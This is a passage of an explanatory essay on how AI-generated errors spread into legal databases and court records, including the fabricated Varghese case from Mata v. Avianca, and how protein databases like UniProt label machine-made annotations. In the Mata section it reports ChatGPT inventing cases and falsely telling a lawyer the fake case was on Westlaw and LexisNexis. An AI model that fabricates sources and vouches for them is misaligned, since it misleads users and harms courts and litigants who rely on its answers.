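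Official websites also use Lexum's technology. New Mexico has used it to summarise the state's case law from the 1990s onward. The Copyright Board of Canada, which sets royalties, has added AI summaries to more than 528 documents on its site, according to Lexum's *The Copyright Board of Canada Provides Users With AI-Generated Summaries*. Clear labels matter even more there because readers could easily mistake a summary for the board's own explanation of its decision.

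### No documented case of an error spreading from a stored summary

An error in an AI summary on CanLII or a similar database could plausibly reach a court document, but there doesn't seem to be any published filing or judgment in which someone traced an error to such a summary. After three years and probably more than a million summaries, the lack of documented cases is mildly reassuring. It would be stronger evidence if people had been looking for such errors and had a good way to recognise them.

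Most of the known AI errors in Canadian courts are citations to cases that do not exist. Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *Inconsistent consequences*, reviewed 177 decisions about parties who had relied on such cases. A mistake in a stored summary would normally lead a lawyer to cite a real case for something it didn't hold. Lawyers made that mistake long before AI, so a judge who noticed it would have little reason to ask whether it came from a CanLII summary.

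An Ontario case from March 2026 shows how hard it can be to find the source of false quotations, even when a judge asks. In *Kapahi Real Estate Inc. v. Elite Real Estate Club of Toronto Inc* (2026), heard in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice, a lawyer filed a written argument with correct CanLII citations to real cases, but seven paragraphs contained quotations that did not appear in those cases. Justice Fred Myers suggested that this might be "the next generation of AI hallucinations".

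The lawyer denied using AI for research or drafting and blamed carelessness and misreading. Myers could not see how that could produce seven false quotations, but he made no finding that AI was responsible. A stored CanLII summary seems an unlikely source, although the judgment does not rule it out. The summaries paraphrase decisions and link to numbered paragraphs, whereas the false quotations had no paragraph numbers. Myers noted that he had no means of examining the lawyer's computer records or online history, and he referred the matter to the Law Society of Ontario.

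## Fabricated cases in court decisions, Westlaw and Lexis

Invented cases are easier to trace than errors from stored summaries. Some have entered Westlaw and Lexis in court decisions. In most of these decisions, the judge describes a false citation that someone else filed. In a few, the judge relied on invented or misdescribed law, and a database can do much less about these decisions.

### How *Varghese* entered the databases

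In 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, alleging that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit because Mata had missed the two-year deadline under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the deadline. His firm had no Westlaw or Lexis account, and its Fastcase subscription gave limited access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT.

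In his sanctions decision in *Mata v. Avianca*, dated June 22, 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel quotes the prompts that Schwartz gave ChatGPT. Schwartz first told it to argue that bankruptcy pauses the deadline, and it gave a general explanation without any cases. He then typed requests such as "show me more cases", and Castel writes that "the chatbot complied by making them up".

One of the fabricated cases was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 decision of the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. In *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused*, Willison reproduces the passage that Mata's lawyers quoted in their brief. In that passage, the invented court considers the argument that bankruptcy pauses the deadline and writes, "We agree."

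Avianca's lawyers reported that they couldn't find most of the cases. Castel couldn't either, and he ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. They filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written. The *Varghese* excerpt named three real judges, though one belonged to a different appeals court, and its docket number came from another case. Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish". The excerpt first described a suit over the death of George Varghese, then switched to a complaint by Anish Varghese, whom an airline had kept off an overbooked flight.

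He fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000 and included the fake opinion in an appendix to his decision. UNC Law Library notes that the court's PDF had a visible watermark reading "DO NOT CITE OR QUOTE AS LEGAL AUTHORITY". Westlaw and Lexis still took in the appendix as ordinary text and added links to the citations in it.

Neither company seems to have explained publicly how this happened, but ordinary ingestion would be enough to cause it. A publisher wants the whole decision, including any appendix, and its software links anything in the form of a citation. The fake opinion contained many citations, and software that detects only citations would ignore a watermark.

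Castel had looked up the citations in *Varghese* and listed what he found. Four of them show why a link based on volume and page alone can mislead:

| Case cited in *Varghese* | Citation given | What is really there |
|---|---|---|
| *Holliday v. Atl. Capital Corp.* | 738 F.2d 1153 | *Gibbs v. Maxwell House* |
| *Hyatt v. N. Cent. Airlines* | 92 F.3d 1074 | Two brief orders in other cases |
| *Zaunbrecher v. Transocean* | 772 F.3d 1278 | *Witt v. Metropolitan Life* |
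| *In re BDC 56 LLC* | 330 B.R. 466 | *In re 652 West 160th LLC* |

The UNC librarian recalls that the links led to "other fake cases". But those cases had no pages, so the links presumably either failed or opened the real decisions in the last column. A reader who clicked on *Holliday* and arrived at *Gibbs* would at least see that the names didn't match.

Other citations in *Varghese* gave the correct name and page of real cases that didn't support the point. One cited *El Al Israel Airlines v. Tseng*, a Supreme Court decision that does not contain the words quoted from it. A link to *Tseng* would have worked and made the fake opinion look better researched.

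When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, it answered that he could find the case on Westlaw and LexisNexis. The text of the fabricated case was later available on both for a few days in June 2023.

People can copy a fake citation forward in much the same way. The lawyers who defended Schwartz and his firm at the sanctions hearing listed three of the invented cases in their brief's table of authorities, its index of sources. They noticed and corrected the error themselves. Castel called it an innocent mistake but gave it as an example of the mischief that fake opinions can cause.

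### The repair, and what it proves

The UNC librarian had been refreshing both services on the night of the decision and emailed contacts at the companies the next morning. Within a few days, both services had replaced the text of *Varghese* with a picture of the fake opinion and added disclaimers, though he doubts that his emails had much to do with it.

Showing the fake opinion as a picture keeps the court's decision complete and lets readers examine the fake. But text searches no longer find the words of *Varghese* in the decision, and the citation software has nothing to link. The protection is weaker against a developer who collects pages to train a model, since programs that turn pictures back into text are common. It also covers only the two companies' copies, because the court's PDF still contained the appendix and any other site could copy it.

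By June 2026, only one other court had cited *Varghese*. The Fifth Circuit named it in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026), a decision disciplining a lawyer, to illustrate the danger of invented cases. Neither Westlaw nor Lexis links the name to anything. Courts have cited *Mata* itself 289 times according to Shepard's and 265 times according to KeyCite. The librarian regards this as a sign of success.

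The count is good evidence that judges haven't mistaken *Varghese* for law, but weaker evidence that the repair is the reason. *Mata* was in the news before Castel ruled, and *Varghese* soon became the best-known fake case in the country, so a lawyer who came across the name had a fair chance of recognising it. Few lawsuits depend on whether bankruptcy pauses the Montreal Convention's deadline, and even a real decision on that point might have gone three years without a citation. The count also leaves out any brief that cited *Varghese* without a judge mentioning it.

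A harder test would be an obscure invented case that stayed in a database as ordinary text for a year or two. There doesn't seem to be a published example, which could mean that containment works well or that nobody has found one.

### The notices on Westlaw and Lexis

When a decision discusses false citations, both companies now leave the citations in the court's text, remove their links and put a notice near the top of the page.

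Westlaw's editor's note usually appears within a day or two of the decision. It warns of "unverified citations, likely generated by AI tools used by a party or counsel" and says that these are "not attributable to the Court", that Westlaw has preserved them as part of the official record, and that "links are unavailable".

LexisNexis was changing its notice in June 2026. The new one warns of "references to unverifiable citations that may be invalid" and explains that they are "relevant to the decision and have not been edited or altered". Beside it is a new Shepard's symbol, a pink triangle with a red exclamation mark. The company also planned to let readers jump to the first suspect citation and see which of four problems it has:

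- a fictional citation
- a fictional case name attached to a real citation for an unrelated case
- a fictional quotation attributed to a real case
- a fictional holding attributed to a real case

These labels would be an improvement because the reader would know what to check. The citation for *Varghese* fits the second label, since 925 F.3d 1339 is a page of *J.D. v. Azar*, a real decision by a different court. The *Farris* briefs contained examples of the third and fourth. None of the labels fits a real case that is no longer good law, but Shepard's signals already cover that.

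The second group is also the one that causes automatic linking errors. Both services have occasionally linked a fake case to the real one with the same citation. LexisNexis intends to prevent this by quarantining suspect citations so that its software can't link them. Besides confusing readers, a wrong link could add a citation to the real case's record in the citator, although there is no report of this.

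On June 5, 2026, the librarian found 889 decisions on Lexis with its older notice and 797 on Westlaw with that company's. Charlotin's database then had 1,058 US cases involving false citations or similar AI errors. A comparison by type of court suggests where the services' coverage is thinner:

| | Federal | State or territorial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin's database | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |
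| Decisions with a notice on Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Decisions with a notice on Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |

The lists don't cover exactly the same decisions. If they did, Lexis would have marked about 93% of the federal decisions and 64% of the state ones, and Westlaw about 90% and 45%. A missing notice doesn't necessarily mean that an editor overlooked a problem. The service may not have the order at all, since legal databases have never held every order from every state trial court.

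The counts also depend on the wording of the notices. The librarian had a Westlaw alert that searched for the notice, and it was only when the alert stopped working that he learned the company had changed the text. The new Lexis notice wasn't searchable yet when he wrote. Anyone trying to filter these decisions out of a training set by searching for the notice would have the same trouble.

Westlaw's editors also classify the subject in the Key Number System under "Use of artificial intelligence", where they had filed 54 headnotes by June 2026.

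The databases add notices after they publish a decision, which leaves a gap. The Lexis copy of *Shahid v. Esaam*, a Georgia appeal from June 2025 about invented cases, began with a warning that this was the first available text from the court and that no editor had reviewed it. *Varghese* was live during a similar gap. A few days' delay probably does little harm to human readers, but software that copies new decisions every night might never retrieve the corrected version.

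### *Shahid v. Esaam*: invented cases in a judge's own order

The judge in *Mata* knew that the cases were fake, but in *Shahid* a trial judge had relied on two fake cases to rule against a party.

Sufyan Esaam filed for divorce in April 2022. He notified his wife, Nimat Shahid, by publication, a method meant for people who can't be found, and the court granted the divorce that July. Shahid, who had moved to Texas, later asked the court to reopen the case, arguing that her husband hadn't made a proper effort to find her. His lawyer's response cited seven cases, none of which appear to exist. The trial court denied Shahid's request in an order that relied on two of those cases.

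In *Shahid v. Esaam*, Judge Watkins (2025) wrote for the Georgia Court of Appeals that the trial court's order "purports to have been prepared by Husband's attorney". American judges often ask the winning side to draft an order for them to sign. If that happened here, the lawyer could have copied the invented cases from her response into the draft order, and the judge could have signed it without anyone checking them. The appeals court made no finding about how the cases got into the order.

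Shahid's lawyers pointed out the fake cases on appeal. The husband's lawyer didn't address the point, and her new brief cited seven more cases that seem to be fake, along with four real ones that had nothing to do with her argument. She cited one of the fake cases to support her request for legal fees. The appeals court fined her $2,500, the most its rules allowed.

The fake citations helped Shahid. She hadn't supplied a transcript of the trial court's hearing, and without one, an appeals court in Georgia normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law. The appeals court held that the two non-existent cases rebutted this presumption. It set aside the order and told the trial court to hold a new hearing.

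A simple search could have caught these citations, but a hurried search might have missed one. Shahid relied on *Reynolds v. Reynolds*, a real Georgia case from 2015, while her husband's lawyer had cited an invented case of the same name from 2008. Someone who searched only for the name would have found a real case and might have stopped there.

The appeals court listed twelve of the invented cases, with their citations, in its appendix. Removing the links and adding a notice makes sense for that list, as it did for *Mata*. It wouldn't work as well for the trial court's order. In its standard notice, Westlaw describes the false citations as "not attributable to the Court", but a judge who relies on a false citation has made it part of the court's reasoning. The Lexis notice avoids this problem because it doesn't assign blame. Readers wouldn't learn from either notice, though, that the ruling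 itself might be unsound.

The order also did damage that didn't depend on a database, because a judge's signature was enough to keep Shahid's divorce closed even if no one else read the order.

### Two federal orders in the summer of 2025

On June 30, 2025, Judge Julien Neals of the federal court in New Jersey issued an opinion in a suit by investors who accused the drug company CorMedix of lying about one of its products. On July 22, a lawyer for CorMedix wrote to him about a series of errors in the opinion. According to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*, the letter named three cases whose outcomes or holdings Neals had misstated, including *Dang v. Amarin Corp.*, a 2024 decision. The opinion also attributed statements to CorMedix that the company was not alleged to have made.

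The next day, Neals told the court clerk to remove the opinion because he had entered it in error (order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, *Federal Judge Withdraws Opinion*, 2025). He filed a corrected version on August 19 (Konnath, *NJ Judge Files Corrected Version Of Error-Filled Opinion*, 2025).

Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked for an explanation. Neals replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, against the rules of both his office and the school. He said the quick withdrawal had avoided "any irreparable harm to litigants or counsel".

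Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi issued the second order on July 20, 2025, in a suit that a teachers' union and others had brought against state officials. It was a temporary restraining order, which stops someone from acting until the court can hear the case properly. According to MeriTalk, the order named parties who weren't in the case, misquoted a statute, made claims the court's record didn't support, and referred to declarations by four people who had nothing to do with the suit.

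Wingate (2025) explained in a letter that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to pull together information from the case file. Someone then posted an early draft that had skipped the usual review. Wingate replaced it on July 23, after the state's lawyers asked for corrections.

As with the *Farris* briefs, checking that the cited cases exist would probably have missed most of these errors. The cases Neals misstated were real, and the errors in Wingate's order mainly concerned facts and parties. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft, and his staff must print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it. The printouts would help catch a mistake like Neals's if somebody read them, but a reviewer could find the four unknown witnesses only by comparing the order with the case file. Neals has since banned his clerks and interns from using AI to draft opinions,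 according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

In all three cases, as in *Detroit Timber*, the errors were discovered because the other side had a reason to object. That protection is missing when a party has no lawyer or doesn't take part. Shahid, for example, was absent when the court first granted the divorce.

### Copies of a withdrawn order

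The CorMedix opinion was public for just over three weeks. According to a commentary on the website Xira, shareholders suing another company, Outlook Therapeutics, cited it as persuasive precedent before Neals withdrew it. This is the closest the American cases come to a complete chain, from a chatbot's errors to a court's decision to lawyers relying on that decision in a different case. The commentary doesn't show that the lawyers repeated any of the false statements, and they may have cited a part of the opinion that was correct. Still, the citation makes Neals's assurance about harm seem a little too confident.

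Removing an order from the court's docket, its official list of filings, doesn't remove other people's copies. Anyone who follows the shareholders' citation will find either no opinion at the court or a copy elsewhere, possibly with no sign that the judge withdrew it. A citator could flag the withdrawal, but there may be no later opinion that discusses it, so an editor would have to notice a short instruction to the clerk. There doesn't seem to be a public account of what Westlaw, Lexis or the free databases did with their copies of either order.

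Wingate removed his first order from public view because he worried that people, especially those without lawyers, would think they could cite it. He has refused to restore it. The clerk's office is keeping a copy, as the rules on court records require, and another copy is attached as an exhibit to a later motion in the same case. A database that collects filings could therefore take in the faulty order from the exhibit, which has a judge's name on it and no withdrawal notice.

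Wingate also said that no policy required him to mark a corrected opinion as substantively different from the original. His staff noted the replacement on the docket, but a downloaded PDF doesn't include that note.

It might have been safer to leave both orders on the docket with "withdrawn" on every page and a link to the replacement. Later readers could then see what had changed, and copies would include the warning. But the warning might not stop databases from ingesting the text, since two ingested *Varghese* despite a large warning on its pages. A separate, machine-readable withdrawal field would be more reliable than a stamp alone.

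### How many decisions, and what the counts leave out

The director of the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts told the Senate that officials knew of incidents "anecdotally" but did not track them nationally. The office collects figures on sanctions only in bankruptcy cases (Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, 2025). Most of what is known therefore comes from lists kept by individuals.

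By November 2026, Charlotin's database contained more than 2,000 decisions worldwide involving AI-fabricated material, according to Hicks. More than 800 of them involved lawyers, and most of the others involved people representing themselves. In the vast majority of the decisions, a court caught someone's error. The total doesn't measure how many invented cases have entered databases as law, or how many judges have relied on one.

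The American part of the list has grown quickly. For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn downloaded the US entries in October 2025 and found 114 that involved lawyers and 160 that involved people without one. By June 2026, the total had reached 1,058, almost four times as many. Some of that growth must reflect wider use of AI, but judges and opposing lawyers had also learned to look for fake citations, and the data don't show how much each contributed.

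Pfefferkorn found that about 90% of the law firms in her sample were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. The AI tool was identified in only 34 of the 114 cases. ChatGPT was involved in 18 of those, Westlaw's tools in six and Lexis's in three. That is too little data to determine which product is riskier, let alone whether an error began with a stored headnote or summary. In some entries, even the use of AI is inferred. Charlotin lists it as "implied" for one bankruptcy matter from July 2025.

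Matthew Lee, a London barrister, keeps a similar list for the UK. He knew of two or three cases in February 2025 and had listed 100 by late October 2026. Lee warns in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) that the list includes suspected and disputed errors, and that he counts entries, which may not all be separate judgments. By his provisional count, 64% of entries involved people representing themselves and 18% involved lawyers or their firms. About a quarter came from employment tribunals and 17% from the High Court.

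All these lists overrepresent errors that are easy to recognise. An opponent who can't find a case will usually complain, and the judge will usually mention it. A misdescribed real case is less likely to reach the lists, because judges have little reason to suspect AI. Lists based on published decisions also miss errors in courts that rarely publish.

### A prosecutor's record and an AI answer in a web search

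In a British case from October 2026, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which handles most prosecutions in England and Wales, was prosecuting a boy over something he had allegedly done when he was 11. His lawyers asked the CPS to reconsider, but on April 21, 2026, a senior prosecutor decided to continue. Her written reasons, which would normally never have become public, cited a 2024 appeal decision called *R v J* three times.

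The CPS disclosed those reasons on October 7, after the boy had challenged the decision in the High Court. His lawyers then discovered that *R v J* did not exist. The prosecutor said she had meant *R v JTB*, a real 2009 House of Lords decision. The boy's lawyers argued that this correction was also wrong, because the legal points she had attributed to *R v J* weren't in *JTB*.

Rose (2026) reports in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* that the judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that it made no difference. They asked whether the principles in her written reasons were wrong in law, whatever their source. The boy's barrister accepted that several were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected the barrister's criticisms of the others. That is a reasonable way to decide whether a prosecution may go ahead. But the case also shows that a false citation can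 accompany a correct statement of law, so checking the statement alone won't expose the citation.

The judgment, [2026] EWHC 2778 (Admin), doesn't explain where *R v J* came from or mention AI. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) relays a report in the *Guardian* that the case came from an AI answer shown during an internet search. The CPS confirmed only that the error arose from legal research on the internet. If the newspaper is right, the prosecutor could have found the invented case without opening a chatbot. Search engines now put AI-generated answers above their ordinary results, where someone doing research can easily mistake them for sources.

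A Chief Crown Prosecutor had confirmed the decision six days after she made it. The false citation then stayed in the file for more than five months, until the boy's lawyers received the document and looked up the case.

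## Protein databases: decades of machine-made annotations and their labels

Biologists have far more experience than lawyers with machine-written records. In January 2026, UniProt, the main public collection of protein data, held 574,627 entries that a person had reviewed and 202,556,314 that only software had annotated, according to DDBJ's *UniProt Release 2026_01* (2026). That is about 350 unreviewed entries for every reviewed one.

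An annotation describes what a protein does, much as a headnote describes what a court decided. Many proteins are enzymes, which speed up specific chemical reactions, and their annotations name those reactions. The closest things to a primary text are a protein's sequence (the order of its amino acids) and the experiments that show what it does.

### How a protein gets its function

Laboratories have tested the functions of only a tiny fraction of known proteins, so software usually predicts the rest. It compares a new sequence with those already in the database, often using a search program called BLAST. A close match suggests that the two proteins have a common ancestor, and related proteins often do the same job. The software then copies the annotation from the old record to the new one, a step biologists call annotation transfer.

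The new record can later serve as the source for another. *Annotation Error in Public Databases* (Schnoes, Brown and colleagues, 2009) describes a protein recorded as a mandelate racemase, although its sequence fitted a different enzyme, fuconate dehydratase. Eleven very similar sequences in the same database had the same wrong name, probably because software had copied it.

A shared misspelling is better evidence of copying than other shared errors, which two laboratories could make independently. *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction* found 99 protein entries with the word "Putaitve" in their descriptions, and 62 of them fell into eight groups of related proteins. The misspelling did no harm, but a wrong function could spread the same way.

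Probabilistic software can make database errors worse by assigning high probabilities to the wrong annotations that result. *Probabilistic annotation of protein sequences based on functional classifications* describes a test in which a program put one protein in the wrong enzyme class with a probability of 1, because the entry for a similar protein in Swiss-Prot, UniProt's reviewed section, contained a mistake. The researchers found the mistake by reading the publication that the entry cited. After they corrected the entry, the program classified the first protein correctly.

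### When copying makes errors compound

In *Percolation of annotation errors in a database of protein sequences* (2002), Gilks and colleagues used probability theory to study how errors spread as annotations are copied, starting with a simple model database. In *Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases* (2005), Gilks, Audit and colleagues applied the theory to databases arranged in several levels and warned of "chains of misannotation". According to Schnoes and colleagues, such models show that copying can seriously degrade a database if it starts with enough errors.

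A simpler model with invented numbers shows how. Let *d* be the share of new records that software copies from existing ones, *u* the chance that copying adds an error to a correct record, *b* the error rate of records made from primary evidence, and *e* the long-run error rate.

A new record can be wrong in three ways. Someone may have made it from evidence and got it wrong, which accounts for (1 − *d*)*b* of new records. Software may have copied a record that was already wrong, which accounts for *de*. Or it may have copied a correct record and introduced a mistake, which accounts for *d*(1 − *e*)*u*. In the long run, new records are wrong as often as old ones, so

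*e* = (1 − *d*)*b* + *de* + *d*(1 − *e*)*u*

and therefore

*e* = ((1 − *d*)*b* + *du*) / (1 − *d* + *du*).

The table uses *b* = 1% and *u* = 2%. The last column shows what would happen if software could copy only from records made from primary evidence.

| Share of new records that are copies | Error rate, copying from any record | Error rate, copying only from primary-evidence records |
|---|---|---|
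| 50% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| 90% | 16.1% | 2.8% |
| 99% | 66.8% | 3.0% |

In both columns, each copy has a 2% chance of introducing an error. When 90% of records are copies and software may copy from any record, the average record is eventually nine copies away from the evidence, and each of those copies could have introduced an error. If software copies only from primary-evidence records, an error in one of them can still spread to many copies, but errors can't accumulate through successive copying. The total error rate then stays below 3%, however many copies there are.

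The same distinction applies to legal text. CanLII's summaries are generated from the opinions themselves, so a model's misreading of one opinion doesn't affect the summary of the next. If new summaries were written from old ones, errors could carry over. Model collapse starts from a similar kind of reuse, when models are trained on model-generated text.

The 16% is a limit that a database may take a long time to approach. If software picks its sources at random from the whole collection, a database in which 90% of new records are copies must grow about 350-fold to close half the gap to that limit. The model also assumes that nobody corrects records and that a protein's closest match is no more reliable than any other. Real databases differ on both points, so the model can explain why errors build up but can't predict an error rate.

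### What researchers found when they checked

Schnoes and colleagues chose 37 enzyme families that laboratories had already studied in detail. The families belonged to six superfamilies, larger groups of related enzymes that carry out different reactions. Copying an annotation from a related protein is riskiest in these groups, because two proteins can look alike and do different things.

They examined 7,255 sequences from four databases: Swiss-Prot, where expert curators write or check the annotations; TrEMBL, UniProt's unreviewed section; GenBank NR, a large archive of sequences that researchers submit; and KEGG, a database of the chemical pathways in cells. They checked whether each sequence resembled the superfamily, resembled the particular family, had the amino acids the reaction needs, and matched a hand-built statistical profile of the family closely enough. They counted a sequence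 as misannotated if it failed any of these tests.

In Swiss-Prot, the error rate was close to zero for most families. In the other three databases, it averaged between 5% and 63%, depending on the superfamily. For ten of the 37 families, more than 80% of the annotations in at least one database were wrong.

About 85% of the errors in GenBank NR were overpredictions, in which the annotation named a specific reaction when the evidence supported only something more general or pointed to a similar family. Davis made much the same mistake when he left the limit on the holding out of his *Hawley* syllabus.

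The share of sequences from these families with a wrong annotation also rose, from almost none of those submitted to GenBank NR in 1993 to about 40% of those submitted in 2005. Schnoes and colleagues mapped the sequences by similarity and date, and often saw one early error followed by a cluster of similar proteins with the same wrong name. They thought copying was a likely explanation, but couldn't confirm it because GenBank's records didn't show where each annotation had come from.

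The researchers searched the literature for experiments that contradicted their judgments, and found such experiments for only six of the 1,155 sequences they had marked as wrong. Laboratories later tested 27 more proteins from these families, and the method had classified 26 correctly.

These families are harder to annotate than most, so the figures don't give an error rate for whole databases. Swiss-Prot mostly covers well-studied proteins, which are easier to get right, so the gap between it and the other databases doesn't measure the value of human review alone. Its curators also made mistakes, such as listing one soybean protein as a glyoxalase although an experiment had shown that it was a glutathione transferase.

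Jones, Brown and Baumann (2007) compared copied annotations with others more directly in *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations*. They studied annotations that use the Gene Ontology (GO), a standard vocabulary for describing what genes and proteins do. They added errors at known rates, measured how much each addition hurt predictions based on similar sequences, and worked backwards to estimate the original error rate. Their estimate was 49% for annotations that curators had made by sequence similarity and 13–18% for the others. Human curators had made both kinds, so having a person involved did not remove the risk of copying from a similar sequence. Some of the difference may be due to the proteins themselves, since curators probably rely on similarity most when they have little other evidence.

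A later, narrower study, *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*, tested 122 proteins from a single enzyme class in the laboratory. Among them, the researchers found four activities that didn't match the annotations. They then inferred from sequence comparisons that at least 78% of the class might be mislabeled. The class was poorly studied, so this figure is a poor guide to the error rate among proteins in general. There doesn't seem to be a newer survey as broad as the one by Schnoes and colleagues, which used data from 2005, so nobody can say with much confidence what share of today's unreviewed entries is wrong.

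### Why corrections don't reach the copies

Some time after downloading their data, Schnoes and colleagues rechecked 111 of the sequences they had found to be misannotated in GenBank NR. Someone had corrected three of the annotations and removed the function from a fourth. The other 107 were unchanged.

Annotation errors persist partly because of how GenBank is designed. It is an archive, intended in part to preserve what researchers submitted, so the annotations belong to the submitters and others usually can't change them. The federal court in New York kept its copy of the fake *Varghese* opinion for a similar reason. An archive has to keep the original mistakes, which is a problem for readers who need a protein's correct function.

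Even when someone corrects the source, the copies may stay wrong. *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network* explains that databases usually update a derived record automatically when they have stored a link to its source. When software has copied only the annotation, there is often no record of the source, so the correction doesn't reach the copy. One set of enzymes was assigned the wrong function in the 1990s, and *Biological databases in the age of generative artificial intelligence* notes that databases and papers were still repeating the error more than 20 years later.

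An annotation can also become false when it is copied without its context. Pfam, a database of protein families, used the name "mandelate racemase/muconate lactonizing enzyme" for a structural part that many different enzymes share. Other databases attached the name to whole proteins without saying where it came from. A reader would reasonably conclude that the protein carried out both reactions, but Schnoes and colleagues point out that no such enzyme exists in this superfamily. They didn't include these cases in their error counts.

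### UniProt's two sections and its evidence codes

UniProt's main protection, which predates all of these studies, is to keep manually curated entries separate from software-annotated ones and mark every entry as reviewed or unreviewed. The manually curated section, Swiss-Prot, first appeared in 1986. TrEMBL was added when sequencing became too fast for the curators, and it holds the entries they had not reached, with annotations generated by software.

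An entry can be labelled "reviewed" even if no one has tested the protein. According to Expasy's *UniProtKB/Swiss-Prot protein knowledgebase release 2026_04 statistics* (2026), 21.2% of Swiss-Prot's 576,073 entries have direct evidence that the protein exists, while for 66.9% its existence is inferred from related proteins. These figures cover only existence, and a protein known to exist can still have an uncertain function. Swiss-Prot is also growing very slowly, gaining 332 sequences between the third and fourth releases of 2026.

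The separation also controls what software copies. Curators write rules for the UniRule system using experimental data from entries that experts have annotated (UniProt, 2015). A rule might give the same name and function to every protein in a particular family. Software applies the rules to TrEMBL and links each annotation to the rule that produced it. This is close to the last column of the table, because the information comes from curated records rather than from any unreviewed entry that matches.

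A faulty rule can produce many wrong annotations, though. UniProt has a second system that derives its own rules, and Bateman, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *UniProt*, report that one update to it produced 9,141 new rules and 119,579,654 predictions, an average of about 13,000 per rule. But because each prediction is linked to its rule, UniProt can find every annotation that a faulty rule produced, which nobody could do for the copied errors in GenBank.

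UniProt also attaches evidence codes to individual statements. In a single entry, the protein's name might be based on an experiment and its location in the cell on a rule. *Exploring protein glycosylation across GlyGen, UniProtKB, and related knowledgebases for data integration* explains that readers can trace each statement to a publication, a rule or an algorithm. These codes are more precise than CanLII's label, which covers a whole summary.

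The codes are also easy for software to use. Someone who wants only experimental results from the Gene Ontology can search for the code "Inferred from Direct Assay". This excludes annotations from automated methods, which make up more than 99% of the GO annotations in one large collection, according to EMBL-EBI's *Electronic Annotation Methods*. A fixed code also avoids the problem the UNC librarian had when Westlaw changed the wording of its notices and his search stopped working. Similarly, Schnoes and colleagues ignored words such as "predicted" and "likely" in annotations because nobody had defined them.

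Readers still can't always trace an annotation to its original evidence. In *Can Inferred Provenance and Its Visualisation Be Used to Detect Erroneous Annotation?*, Bell, Collison and Lord (2013) found that UniProt entries reused whole sentences very widely, often without making this explicit, so a reader might be unable to tell where a sentence first appeared. Some protein names also come directly from the researchers who submitted the sequence. The evidence code can show that UniProt imported such a name, but not whether the submitter had a good reason for it.

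UniProt has recently made its unreviewed section much smaller. Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder (2026), in *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome*, counted 125.9 million entries that had moved to an archive in 2025 and another 58.8 million due to leave in 2026. About 141 million would remain, including everything in Swiss-Prot. UniProt did this to reduce redundancy, mostly by keeping a representative set of proteins for each species. With fewer near-identical entries, a repeated mistake should look less like agreement among many sources. But UniProt did not check annotations when selecting entries, so it can archive a correct one and keep a wrong one. Unusual organisms also lose a larger share of their entries than most, with only 22.6% due to stay for archaea, a group of single-celled organisms.

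### Names from a language model

In 2022, UniProt had more than 50 million entries labelled only "uncharacterized protein", because none of its rules applied to them. Google Research had developed ProtNLM, a language model that generates an English name for a protein from its amino acid sequence. UniProt used it to name over 40 million of these proteins, according to EMBL-EBI's *Natural language processing for rapid protein annotation*. One of UniProt's curators called the results "overall remarkably good", but the announcement doesn't give an error rate.

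Google's researchers trained ProtNLM on protein names from Swiss-Prot and TrEMBL, after removing or tidying names they thought unsuitable. Software had copied or predicted many of the TrEMBL names, so ProtNLM learned partly from derived records. It may therefore repeat errors from those records when naming proteins that have no close match, which older methods would have left unnamed. A successor trained on TrEMBL would also learn from ProtNLM's predictions, unless its developers used the evidence codes to exclude them.

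Andreea Gane, who led much of the work at Google, acknowledged in UniProt's *How artificial intelligence can help us annotate protein names* (2022) that such models can produce names that "look plausible but are incorrect". A protein can have several correct names, so a name that differs from UniProt's isn't necessarily wrong. When little is known about a protein, even an expert may not be able to tell whether a name is correct.

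UniProt revised the names in its next release. Google had added models that also took account of the organism, which made ProtNLM less likely to give a non-viral protein a name normally found in viruses, such as "capsid protein". UniProt replaced a name when the new system gave its own answer a higher score. This was a limited form of correction, because the score measures the model's confidence and nobody had tested most of these proteins before or after the change.

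Readers can see that a name came from ProtNLM, but in 2022 the entry didn't show the model's score or its other suggestions. Anyone who wanted those had to run a separate program. Another program looked for supporting evidence by searching the protein's own entry and those of related proteins for the predicted name. This may catch some odd results, but the related entries could have been in ProtNLM's training data, which would make a match weak confirmation.

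MaizeGDB, a database for maize researchers, has already copied names from UniProt's first release of ProtNLM names into its own files. The file names mention ProtNLM, which identifies the source. But UniProt changed some of the protein names one release later, and any copy not updated since will still contain the old ones.

Bateman and colleagues reported that more than 28 million proteins had ProtNLM names by mid-2024. They don't explain why this is lower than the 2022 figure. UniProt may have removed redundant entries, found better names by other methods or withdrawn some of the predictions. The paper also reported that UniProt was testing whether language models could write first drafts of summaries from scientific papers, which would at least base the summaries on primary evidence.

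### Do users heed the codes?

No one seems to have measured how many researchers check the evidence codes before using an annotation. Recent papers suggest that practice varies.

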